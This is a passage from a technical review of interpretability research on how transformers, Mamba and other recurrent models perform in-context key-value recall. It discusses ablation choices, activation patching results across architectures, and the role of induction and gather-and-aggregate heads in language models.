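The network writes a constant vector at every position, and the previous-token head uses it to attend one place back regardless of the tokens. Both heads attend correctly as long as this vector is present, although copying still gets somewhat worse. Zero ablation alone would have suggested instead that the network processes the individual tokens for both heads.

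"Mean ablation" can also refer to different procedures. Bajaj and colleagues give the ablated head uniform attention over the sequence, so it still outputs an average of what it reads. This reduced recall less than zeroing the head did. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, instead inserts each head's average activation over ordinary English text. That average may differ greatly from the head's average on lists of random pairs.

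A researcher must also decide whether to let the ablation change later heads' attention patterns. In their main results, Olsson and colleagues recorded every attention pattern in the intact model and forced the ablated model to use the same patterns. This isolates what a head contributes to the content that later heads copy. But the previous-token head matters for recall mainly because its output determines where the induction head attends. With frozen patterns, the induction head would still attend to the 3 even with the previous-token head removed, so that head would appear unimportant. When Fittschen and colleagues removed both previous-token heads without freezing patterns, one induction head's score fell from 0.70 to 0.01.

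### Redundant heads and random controls

Ablating one head at a time can miss a mechanism that exists in several copies. Suppose two heads each raise the logit of the right answer by 10 relative to three wrong ones. Removing either head leaves the probability of the right answer above 99.9 percent, but removing both lowers it to 25 percent. Backup heads cause the same problem because they contribute little in the intact model but take over when the main head is missing. Removing heads cumulatively, in order of their scores, can reveal both kinds of redundancy.

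In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many heads had to be ablated before a model lost 80 percent of its ability to complete a repeated pair of random tokens. Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters required 22 and 28 ablations, while Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion required only 2, 6 and 6. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, arguing that circuits concentrate in fewer places when several heads share keys and values.

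The count may exaggerate the difference, though. Venkatesh notes that ablating a shared key-value head disrupts every query head that uses it. In Qwen2.5, six or seven query heads share each key-value head, so the 2, 6 and 6 ablations could have affected as many as 14, 36 and 42 query heads. By that count, the Qwen circuits may be no more concentrated than Pythia's. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families had different training data.

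Removing any hundred heads may damage a model, so ablation needs a control. Crosbie and Shutova removed random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, which prevents a difference between layers from being mistaken for a difference between heads. Bajaj and colleagues chose random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores but did not match them to the induction heads by layer.

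In their main test, they gave models 500 random words, repeated one from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. With 100 induction heads removed, that probability was 0.00018 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.00589 after removing 100 random heads. Removing random heads often raised the probability above the intact model's. They suggest that some of the removed heads normally counteract recall, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean the experiment went wrong.

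The intact models gave the right word a low probability partly because the prompt gave no indication that the list should be repeated. When the prompt contained examples of lists being repeated, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B continued from one item to the next with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this probability to 0.28, compared with 0.90 after removing 50 random heads.

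### Heads that score high but matter little

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zeroed the top induction head in each of eight small language models and compared the damage with that from zeroing 24 random heads. All eight induction heads had attention scores between 0.869 and 0.978. The damage was clearly larger than for random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. In Pythia-70M, removing the feed-forward network in the same layer did more damage than removing the head. Heads with similarly high scores can therefore differ widely in how much their removal damages the model.

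The result can also depend on the test. Pythia-160M had the highest induction score of the eight models, and its top head mattered for copying. But Venkatesh found that the same model could not complete a single repeated pair and concluded that it had no working induction circuit. The results may differ because the copying test repeats a longer passage, which gives the model more tokens to match. The single-pair test is closer to key-value recall.

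Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads through the training data. They mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the pretraining text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. They then ablated the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer, which in models this small can only mean about one head per layer. The table gives the change in accuracy on simple tasks learned from examples in the prompt:

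| Model | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | With repeated sequences: induction heads | With repeated sequences: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text depended more on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the added sequences created redundant heads, but they did not test this by removing more heads. The gap at 0.13 billion parameters is less convincing than it looks because removing random heads changed accuracy by as much as 17 percent. At 1 billion, the model trained on natural text had higher peak scores and lost more accuracy under ablation, so the two measures are consistent at that size.

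High scores are still useful for choosing which heads to examine. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) scored every head in OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model, and found that heads unimportant for learning from examples generally had low prefix-matching scores.

### Serial recall in models with and without attention

Mamba has no attention weights to average. The weights it gives to past inputs differ between channels, can be negative and need not sum to one. The short convolution has also already mixed each input with its neighbours, so a large weight on position 4 may reflect nearby tokens as well as the token at position 4.

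*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, EACL 2026), from the same group as *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, offers a way around this. It compares four transformers with three state-space or recurrent models on a serial-recall test. One token recurs throughout a random sequence, followed by a different token each time, and then appears once more at the end. The paper measures the average probability that each model then gave to the tokens that had followed it earlier.

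In the transformers, ablating the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads with the highest induction scores lowered recall more than ablating random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved ten heads or fewer. The effects were small in absolute terms, with a median difference of 0.000035. The largest was in Llama, where ablating 100 induction heads lowered the probability by 0.000224 from about 0.001, while ablating random heads left it almost unchanged.

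For the models without ordinary attention scores, they ranked channels by gradient attribution:

s(c) = average of |u(c) · ∂ log p(y) / ∂u(c)|,

where u(c) is what channel c adds to the residual stream and p(y) is the probability of the token to be recalled. The product estimates how much log p(y) would change if u(c) were zero. They then zeroed the channels with the highest scores. The table gives the percentage of the recall signal lost, and a negative number means that recall increased:

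| Channels removed | Mamba | Falcon-Mamba | RecurrentGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, high attribution | 67.8 | 11.2 | −17.2 |
| 1%, random | −91.7 | 35.7 | 9.6 |
| 5%, high attribution | 98.4 | 92.6 | 68.2 |
| 5%, random | 6.2 | 11.0 | 43.2 |
| 10%, high attribution | 94.2 | 90.4 | 96.9 |
| 10%, random | 58.3 | 38.5 | 58.9 |

At 5 and 10 percent, the selected channels mattered more than random ones in all three models, but at 1 percent the random channels mattered more in two of them, so the evidence for a very small set of recall channels is weak. RecurrentGemma also has local attention layers, which may do part of the recall.

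A second test, closer to associative recall, gave the model five triples of a context token, a shared token and a target, and the model had to return the target for one context. Removing 5 percent of Mamba's channels reduced the signal by 64.1 percent when the channels had high attribution and by 27.3 percent when they were chosen at random.

Bajaj and colleagues describe the channels as functionally analogous to induction heads, but the two are selected differently. An induction score depends only on where a head attends, so the damage from ablating the head is new evidence. Gradient attribution selects channels by their estimated effect on the answer, and ablating them then measures nearly the same thing. The model could need the selected channels for any confident prediction. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after the same ablation would help to rule this out, but it would not show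 whether a channel joins the key to the value, stores the pair or retrieves it. Researchers investigate that by swapping activations between inputs.

### Predicting induction heads from weights alone

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) proposes a way to find candidate heads without running the model. The method applies to models that use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in the attention queries and keys by angles proportional to position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly, so a head that relies on the slow pairs can match content largely independently of the distance between tokens.

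Let G(Δ) be the matrix that determines a head's attention scores at distance Δ. Bento's measure is

ρ = average over Δ of ‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²,

with distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If ρ is zero, the head's attention scores don't depend on distance at any of these values.

Induction heads should have a low ρ because they match content wherever it occurs. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. Fittschen and colleagues independently support this explanation. In their four induction heads, the slow pairs accounted for 84 to 88 percent of the squared length of the attention queries and keys, whereas their previous-token heads needed the fast pairs to locate the preceding token.

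ρ is an imprecise search tool, though. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 30 percent by ρ, which leaves about 300 of 1,024 heads to check. A head that attends to the earlier C instead of the 3 after it also matches content, so it could have an equally low ρ. ρ doesn't measure what a head copies, and Bento tested it only on induction heads, although the paper's title refers to head specialisation in general. Using ρ also saves little work, because the ordinary induction score takes only a few runs on random tokens and no real data.

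## Swapping activations to find where key and value are joined

Interchange interventions, or activation patching, can show where a model of any architecture joins a task key to its value. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one token, copies a single activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output. Attention scores and ablation identify components that recall depends on, but they don't show where the key and value are joined.

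### The procedure on the running example

1. Run the model on "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" and save its activations. Suppose it gives the right answer, 3, a probability of 0.98.
2. Corrupt one task key by changing the C at position 3 to a K, which gives "A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 C". No key now matches the query, so the probability of 3 falls to that of a guess among the four digits, 0.25.
3. Run the corrupted input again, but overwrite the activation at one position and one depth with the activation saved from the original run. Let the rest of the computation proceed as usual.
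4. Measure the probability of 3, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for other positions.

The corrupted input still contains the 3 and lacks only the evidence that a C came before it. If restoring one saved activation brings back the answer, the activation must contain that evidence.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues call the probability in step 4 the restored likelihood. A convenient summary is the share of the lost probability that returns:

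(restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted).

If restoring position 4 raises the probability of 3 to 0.97, the share is 0.72/0.73, or about 0.99.

The depth of the swap matters as much as the position. At the model's input, the two runs differ only at position 3, so restoring that position would recover the answer whatever mechanism the model uses. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of words that a prompt redefines, notes that patching early at the positions where two prompts differ is close to replacing the input. Arora, Rathi and colleagues therefore swap activations at the input to the second layer, where restoring position 3 no longer repairs any copies the first layer has made at other positions.

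The candidate mechanisms predict different results at that depth:

| Restoring this position brings the answer back | What the first layer did | Mechanisms that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Value (position 4) | Stored the key with its value | Induction circuit, or a short convolution in a layer of its own |
| Query (position 9) | Brought the decisive information to the query | Direct retrieval in the first layer, or Q-composition |
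| Key (position 3) | Left the key where it was | Direct retrieval in the second layer |
| None of these | Put the information elsewhere or spread it over several positions | Undecided |

If the model never used the key, the corruption does no damage and there is nothing to restore.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this swap, which puts an original activation into the corrupted run, denoising. It tests whether the activation is sufficient for the answer. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the original run and tests whether the intact activation is necessary. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model stores the pair (C, 3) at positions 4 and 5 and needs only one copy. Denoising either position restores the answer, but noising either one alone doesn't change it. If the model needs both copies, denoising only one doesn't restore the answer, and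 noising only one destroys it.

### Seven architectures on one task

Arora, Rathi and colleagues published their comparison in 2025 and revised it in January 2026. Each sequence contained 32 pairs, a divider and one query, with keys and values from separate parts of a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. They trained two-layer models on 100,032 sequences for 16 passes, or about 50,000 steps. They varied the width from 16 to 256 and the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.03, and analysed the best learning rate at each width. These are the probabilities of the right answer at width 256, in percent:

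| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

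Swapping activations at the value restores essentially all of the lost probability in Attention and Based. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, swapping them at the query does the same. In all five models, swapping at either of the other two positions restores almost none of it.

H3 and BaseConv, a simple gated-convolution model, failed to learn the task. BaseConv's accuracy is 8.5 percent, above the 3 percent expected from guessing evenly among 32 values, but almost none of it comes from the pairing, since corrupting the key lowers it only to 7.8 percent. The restored share can't be used to identify a mechanism in a model that hasn't learned the task. For example, corruption lowers H3's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points at both width 64 and width 128, but the narrower model recovers all of the loss at the query and the wider one recovers all of it at the key.

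Mamba at width 32 was the only model that learned the task but did not fit the pattern. It gave the right answer a probability of 74.4 percent. Swapping activations at the key restored that probability to 70.9 percent, but swapping them at the query restored it to only 3.4 percent. In this model, retrieval happened in the second layer. The mechanism therefore depends on the trained network and can't be inferred from the architecture alone. Only one model was selected per width, so it is hard to say how common such exceptions are. DeltaNet's score also dropped from 85.3 percent at width 64 to 55.5 percent at width 128, then rose to 84.8 percent at width 256, so the drop looks more like an accident of training than an effect of width.

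If Mamba and Hyena need only one layer for recall, as the swaps suggest, removing the other should do little harm. Arora, Rathi and colleagues checked this without any intervention. At width 256, Mamba answered 96.25 percent of queries correctly with one layer and 91.25 percent with two, while Hyena answered 31.56 percent with one and 29.69 percent with two. Attention and Based failed with one layer. Q-composition needs two layers, so the one-layer result also makes it an unlikely explanation for Mamba's recovery at the query. In three-layer models, Mamba and Hyena still mostly wrote the answer in the first layer. A few Mamba models did so in the last layer, and none in the middle one.

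Arora, Rathi and colleagues mistakenly gave position embeddings to every architecture instead of only to attention, so they ran the comparison both with and without them. Without the embeddings, attention's accuracy at width 256 fell from 100 to 5.62 percent, as one would expect if its first layer has to find the previous position.

### The change of verdict on Mamba

In the 2025 version of the study, Arora, Rathi and colleagues concluded that Mamba does not perform induction, by which they meant storing the key's information at the value before retrieving it. Mamba recovered only at the query or, in one case, at the key, so they classified its method as direct retrieval.

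All those swaps took place at the boundaries of layers and their main components, so they can't separate a Mamba layer's short convolution from the state update that follows it. The 2025 version listed this as a limitation. Mamba's fast implementation runs as a single optimised operation, so ordinary tools can't reach the values inside it.

There was already reason to suspect that the convolution joins key and value. Mamba's filter normally covers four tokens, and Arora, Rathi and colleagues shortened it step by step. Models with a filter of three or two tokens learned the task, but those with a one-token filter or none had near-zero accuracy. A filter must cover at least two tokens to include the preceding one, so the models failed exactly when the convolution could no longer perform the association step. Part of the effect may come from training, since Okpekpe and Orvieto's tuned one-layer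 Mamba did nearly as well without the convolution. Based also failed when a long convolution replaced its short one. Hyena recalled poorly despite having a short convolution, so a short convolution alone is not enough.

For the revision, Arora, Rathi and colleagues loaded the trained weights into a slower, plain implementation of Mamba and confirmed that performance was unchanged. They then corrupted the key as before and restored the output of the short convolution, just before the state update, averaging over 64 inputs. In one model, of width 32, the key's information reached the value in the second layer. In the other nine, the information was at the next key, which in the running example is the F at position 5, two places after the C.

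The revised paper's section "Actually, Mamba does do induction" reports that the short convolution performs the association step and the recurrent state handles only retrieval. The abstract still includes the older finding that state-space models other than Based seem to compute the association only at the last position, in a single layer. Both findings hold at the locations the researchers measured.

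### Why the next key?

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had found a similar shift in a 370-million-parameter Mamba model trained on text. The model had to complete sentences with the one name not yet repeated. In layer 39, each name seemed to enter the recurrent state one token late. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution had moved the names.

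Ensign and Garriga-Alonso swapped parts of the convolution to test whether an earlier layer or layer 39 had moved a name to its new position. The convolution's filter has one slice of weights for the current token and one for each of the three tokens before it. At the new position, the slice for the current token would matter if an earlier layer had moved the name, and the slice for the preceding token would matter if layer 39 had. The results supported layer 39 as the source of the shift, but they did not know why it occurs.

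Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same thing in the induction circuit of a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Because of its local convolution, the model often writes a token's information into its state at the next position, which they called the "Off-by-One motif".

This one-position delay may explain the result on the recall task. If Mamba writes the 3 into its state one position late, it writes it at the F. To store the 3 under the right key, the layer also needs the C at that position, two places after the C appears. A four-token filter at position 5 covers 2, C, 3 and F, so it includes both. The swaps by Arora, Rathi and colleagues don't test this explanation because they corrupt only the key. Corrupting the 3 and restoring the convolution's output at position 5 would show whether the model also stores the value from there.

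The join doesn't have to happen at the next key, because Mamba learned the task with a two-token filter. At position 5, that filter covers only 3 and F, so within a single layer C and 3 can meet only at position 4. Koren and colleagues found this arrangement in a simplified Mamba with a two-token filter, where each token was stored alongside the one before it. The position of the join may therefore depend on the filter's length.

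### Choosing where to swap

When swapping an activation fails to restore the answer, it rules out only the position and component tested. An induction circuit stores the key at the value, so that was the obvious place to test. But in nine models out of ten, swapping activations only at the value would not have restored the answer, even inside Mamba's layer, and a researcher might have concluded that the convolution played no part.

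For models this small, there is little reason to choose in advance which activations to swap. A sequence with 32 pairs, a divider and a query has 66 tokens, so restoring the convolution's output at every position in both layers takes 132 swaps per sequence. Testing every position would also detect a model that keeps several copies, because more than one position would restore the answer. If no single position did, the researcher could restore pairs or groups of neighbouring positions. The groups should not be too large, since restoring everything between the key and the query would recover the answer without showing where key and value are joined.

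### How wide a definition of induction can be

Whether Mamba performs induction depends on the definition:

| Requirement | Attention | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A softmax attention head finds the earlier C and copies what followed it | Yes | No | No |
| Between the layers, the position of the 3 contains a usable record of the C | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model joins C to 3 somewhere, then uses the query to fetch the 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

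The broadest definition is useful because it captures something the three models share despite their different components. It also covers the hand-built H3 layer, which joins and retrieves in a single step through the network. It would still exclude Q-composition, where the model never stores the key with the value, and any model that only guesses from the values in the table.

But the broader definition of induction excludes few methods that would solve the task. Most ways of returning the right value involve joining it to its key first, so finding that a successful model performs "induction" adds little to what its accuracy score already shows. The narrower definitions lead to predictions that are easier to disprove. A model that stores the key-value pair at the value's position between layers should fail when it has only one layer, as attention and Based did. Mamba succeeded with one layer,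 so its mechanism differs from theirs in a way that matters for design, even if the same name fits all three. Stating which component performs each step avoids the dispute over the name. In Mamba, the short convolution joins the pair and the recurrent state retrieves it.

### Associative Treecall

Arora, Rathi and colleagues designed Associative Treecall so that a fixed shift would no longer join every key to its value. A probabilistic context-free grammar generates the sequences, using weighted rules that replace single symbols with strings of symbols until only ordinary tokens are left. The last token in every rule is the head. When queried about another token, the model must answer with that token's head.

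For example, suppose that S becomes "X r g" and X becomes "p q h", which gives the sequence "p q h r g". The head of the inner phrase is h, so h is the correct answer for p and q. The head of the outer phrase is g, so g is the correct answer for h and r. The value h is two places after p but one place after q, and longer phrases lead to longer distances. The grammars had 40 replaceable symbols, up to five rules for each, up to five symbols per rule and a maximum depth of 10.

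The architectures mostly used the same mechanisms as before. Attention and Based recovered when activations were swapped at the value, and Mamba recovered when they were swapped at the query or the key. Models that used direct retrieval did so in either layer with smaller vocabularies, but always in the second layer with the larger vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

Without its short convolutions, Mamba could not learn the ordinary task, but Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that it still reached 93.4 percent on Treecall. Restoring the original activations at the value now recovered the model's answer, so it had learned the two-layer induction that attention uses, with its recurrent state replacing the previous-token head. Mamba's state update can therefore perform the association step, although the convolution performs it in a standard Mamba.

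The 93.4 percent would be weak evidence by itself, because much of Treecall is predictable from the grammar. At width 256, attention scored 96.25 percent with two layers and 74.69 percent with only one. The recovery at the value is more informative, since restoring the key would not help a model that relied only on the grammar. The predictability may also explain why Mamba learned this task without convolutions but not the ordinary one, because partial knowledge of the grammar improves predictions from the start of training, while random pairs have no such structure to learn. No experiment has separated this effect from those of other differences between the tasks, such as vocabulary size.

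Arora, Rathi and colleagues also tested whether one mechanism generalises better than the other. They trained models on 80 percent of the possible query-answer combinations and tested them on the rest. At width 256, attention's accuracy fell from 95.62 percent on familiar combinations to 68.12 percent on new ones. H3, which had done poorly on the familiar combinations, beat Mamba on the new ones at three of the five widths. The swaps gave nearly the same results on both sets, except that BaseConv's induction largely disappeared on new combinations. The team concluded that induction is not the more general mechanism, so finding it in a model doesn't guarantee better performance on unfamiliar data.

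Asking for the last token of the same phrase instead of the head was not useful. Almost every model scored above 80 percent on this query because the grammar's rules often determine that token in advance.

### Synthetic data and unnatural mixtures

All these models were trained only to do recall on artificial sequences. A model trained on text uses its layers for many other things and may solve recall differently. The shifted names in text-trained Mambas show that at least one detail carries over, and Treecall shows that attention's solution doesn't depend on adjacent pairs. Neither result establishes that large language models join keys and values in the same place. Establishing that requires interventions in those models.

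Another objection is that a restored run combines one activation from the original sequence with all the others from the corrupted one, a mixture that never arises in normal use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over this problem. Critics argued that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the resulting explanation can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour.

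This criticism applies less to the recall experiments than to many others, because both sequences are ordinary lists of pairs and the saved activation comes from a real run. To explain the results, a dormant pathway would also have to restore the answer to almost exactly its original probability and agree with the effects of removing a layer or shortening the filter. That seems unlikely, though noising the same positions would be a useful further check.

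### Several explanations for the same interventions

Even a perfect set of swaps may not identify one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues tested this in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched it in two ways:

- They looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, and found 85. They then listed the ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates. There were 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total.
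- They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, but didn't reduce it to one.

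Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Comparing a network with an algorithm requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If that map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. The comparison is informative only if the researcher limits the map, for instance to linear functions.

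These results count heavily against claims that a network implements one particular algorithm in one particular set of neurons. They are a weaker objection to the swaps in recall models, which replace the whole activation at a position. The swaps require no fitted map and no search over thousands of groups of neurons, so a match is unlikely to come from trying many candidates. However, a full recovery at the value shows only that the position contains the information about the key that the rest of the model needs. It doesn't show how the activation encodes the key or which computation put it there.

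Whether a model relies on a single mechanism may also depend on its confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative groups with the same effect were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This suggests that a single mechanism is more likely to be found in the attention models, which gave the right answer a probability of 100 percent, than in Hyena, which gave it 29.9 percent.

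Two circuits can also look different and compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues used a copying task, in which "A B C D … A B C" should continue with D, and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. An automated search produced 75 circuits in five Pythia language models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but they worked on each other's inputs, and in models above 70 million parameters a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. Interchange interventions confirmed that the internal representations were interchangeable. The method could detect a difference, since it found one in small transformers that Makou and colleagues had trained to follow two distinct rules.

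Their circuits consisted of connections between components and did not distinguish token positions, which are the main concern in recall. Still, the result suggests that not every structural difference between two models is a difference in mechanism. Mamba joins the key and value at the next key, and this may be only a structural difference.

One reply is to decide in advance how detailed the explanation should be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats explaining a computation as finding what makes a causal difference, and allows descriptions at different levels of abstraction. "Join the pair, then retrieve the value" and "store the C at position 4" can both correctly describe the same model, but only the second, more detailed description predicts what happens when a researcher swaps the activation at position 4.

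Another reply is to look for properties that all equivalent solutions share. Koren and colleagues point out that rotating one weight matrix in their simplified Mamba and reversing the rotation in the next leaves the output unchanged. Individual matrices therefore can't identify the circuit, but certain products of them stay the same. One product determines which stored pairs respond to a query, and another determines what they return. If the model stores each token with its predecessor, the query should be compared only with the stored predecessor, and the output should contain only the token that followed. In a trained linear model, the products had almost exactly this structure.

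They also multiplied the recurrent state, which looked random, by the matrices that translate it back into vocabulary symbols. The result resembled a table with an entry for each key-value pair in the input, as expected if the model had stored the pairs in compressed form. This is good evidence for how the simplified model works, but the analysis leaves out the standard Mamba's gates and nonlinear steps.

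In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share a mechanism without naming it. They create several variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether internal representations differ more between the models than among variants of the same model. A score near 1 means the test can't distinguish the models.

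One test of the method used six known algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. Scores were high between models with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A similar comparison of Based and Mamba on recall could show whether they differ about as much as two sorting algorithms do or as much as sorting and counting do. Researchers would first have to know which parts of each model can change without affecting recall, so the method still depends on interventions.

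## Whether recall circuits matter in models trained on text

In a model trained on text, perhaps only a few predictions require looking something up in the input. Researchers have therefore measured how often recall matters in ordinary text and how disabling the attention heads that perform it affects a language model.

### Recall tokens in ordinary text

In 2023, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues compared attention with convolutional and recurrent models on the Pile, a large collection of text. They had no direct way to tell which predictions require retrieval, so they counted a token as a recall token if it completed a two-token phrase that had already appeared in the same passage and occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. If a passage mentions "Tim Rice" twice, for example, the second "Rice" would qualify. The frequency limit excludes phrases such as "of the", which a model can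 memorise. About 6.4 percent of tokens met the rule.

The table gives perplexities for their smaller models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Share of the gap due to recall tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | – |
| Hyena | 158 | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
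| RWKV | 169 | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
| H3 | 168 | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88.4% |
| Long convolution only | 128 | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 | 40.1% |

The last column is the difference in log perplexity on recall tokens, multiplied by the share of such tokens and divided by the overall difference. For Hyena, the product is 0.84 × 0.064, or 0.054, and the overall difference is 0.052, so recall tokens account for the whole gap. On all other tokens, Hyena was slightly better than attention. Averaged over all models, recall tokens account for 82 percent of the gap. Even with 1.4 billion parameters, Hyena had a perplexity of 3.43 on recall tokens, compared with 2.41 for an attention model with 70 million.

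The rule identifies retrieval only roughly, because it misses cases where the earlier mention used different words and includes some tokens that a model could predict from the topic alone. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also changed the architecture. They added three attention layers to a convolutional model of about 360 million parameters and applied attention only at selected positions. Perplexity on recall tokens was 6.17 with attention at random positions, no better than the 5.98 of the model without attention. It fell to 2.35 with attention only at tokens that had already occurred in the passage, close to the 1.98 of a full attention model. The convolutional model's deficit therefore came largely from difficulty looking up repeated tokens.

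### What newer recurrent models changed

In November 2026, Johan Lindqvist and Antonio Orvieto repeated the analysis on newer designs in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. Their models had about 340 million parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. Only 1.7 percent of tokens met the rule, partly because the text and the tokenizer were different. The table gives each model's loss minus that of softmax attention, in nats:

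| | DeltaNet | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall tokens | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Other tokens | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

In *Zoology*, the gap on recall tokens was about 0.65 nats for Hyena and RWKV at a similar size. The newer models have closed most of that gap, as far as results on different texts can be compared. Going by these rounded figures, recall tokens also account for less of the overall gap, roughly 7 to 20 percent in the first three models compared with 82 percent in the 2023 models. Kimi Delta Attention, which combines the delta rule with learned forgetting, predicts text slightly better than softmax attention overall but is still worse at recall.

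The recurrent models' remaining weakness was largest where an induction head would help most. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured loss on the second mention of rare words when the first was at least 512 tokens back. The recurrent models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than attention's when the same token preceded both mentions, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher when the preceding tokens differed.

Lack of memory doesn't seem to be the main cause of recurrent models' long-distance gap on recall tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single DeltaNet layer, with the same state size as a layer in their language models, directly on MQAR. It retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from 16,000 tokens. Training on ordinary text apparently does too little to teach recurrent models this kind of retrieval. In the last fifth of language-model training, the researchers repeated sentences within the context and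 gave more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context. Together, the changes closed the gap but made general prediction slightly worse. The attention model had only standard training, so the result doesn't show that the two architectures learn recall equally well from the same data.

### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for the components that perform retrieval in pretrained models. One of their tests was a small dictionary with entries such as "scallops:84", each on its own line, followed by a question about one key. They describe two kinds of heads:

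- A **gather head** collects the content of each line at its last token, the line break. This is the association step.
- An **aggregate head**, in a later layer, attends from the end of the prompt to the line breaks and takes the content of the matching one. This is the retrieval step.

The work is divided as in the induction circuit, but the joined key and value are stored one token after the value instead of at the value. Most of the Mamba models that Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained on recall also joined the key and value one token after the value, though the lists in that training had no line breaks.

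The best-known result concerns MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The model answers with a letter, so it must find the right option and retrieve its label. Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and removed all but one attention head from each of the last two of those layers. This model still scored 66 percent. Removing either of those two heads reduced the score to about 25 percent, which is chance, while the average on six tests of knowledge and common sense stayed at 39 percent.

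This shows that one pair of heads can be enough, but it overstates the full model's dependence on them. Bick and colleagues had already removed any heads that might have served as backups. Guessing would score about 33 percent on the six knowledge tests, so the cut-down model's score also had little room to fall. With 20 dictionary entries, the full model's accuracy fell from 85.6 percent to 76 percent without the gather head and to 62 percent without the aggregate head.

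Their ablations of complete models are better evidence. They ranked heads by how much each one's removal hurt dictionary retrieval, then removed the highest-ranked. SWDE tests the extraction of facts from web pages:

| Model | Heads removed | MMLU | SWDE | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (attention) | 0 | 68.1% | 90.8% | 68.5% |
| | 20 | 38.1% | 79.5% | 64.8% |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | 0 | 65.1% | 91.7% | 70.6% |
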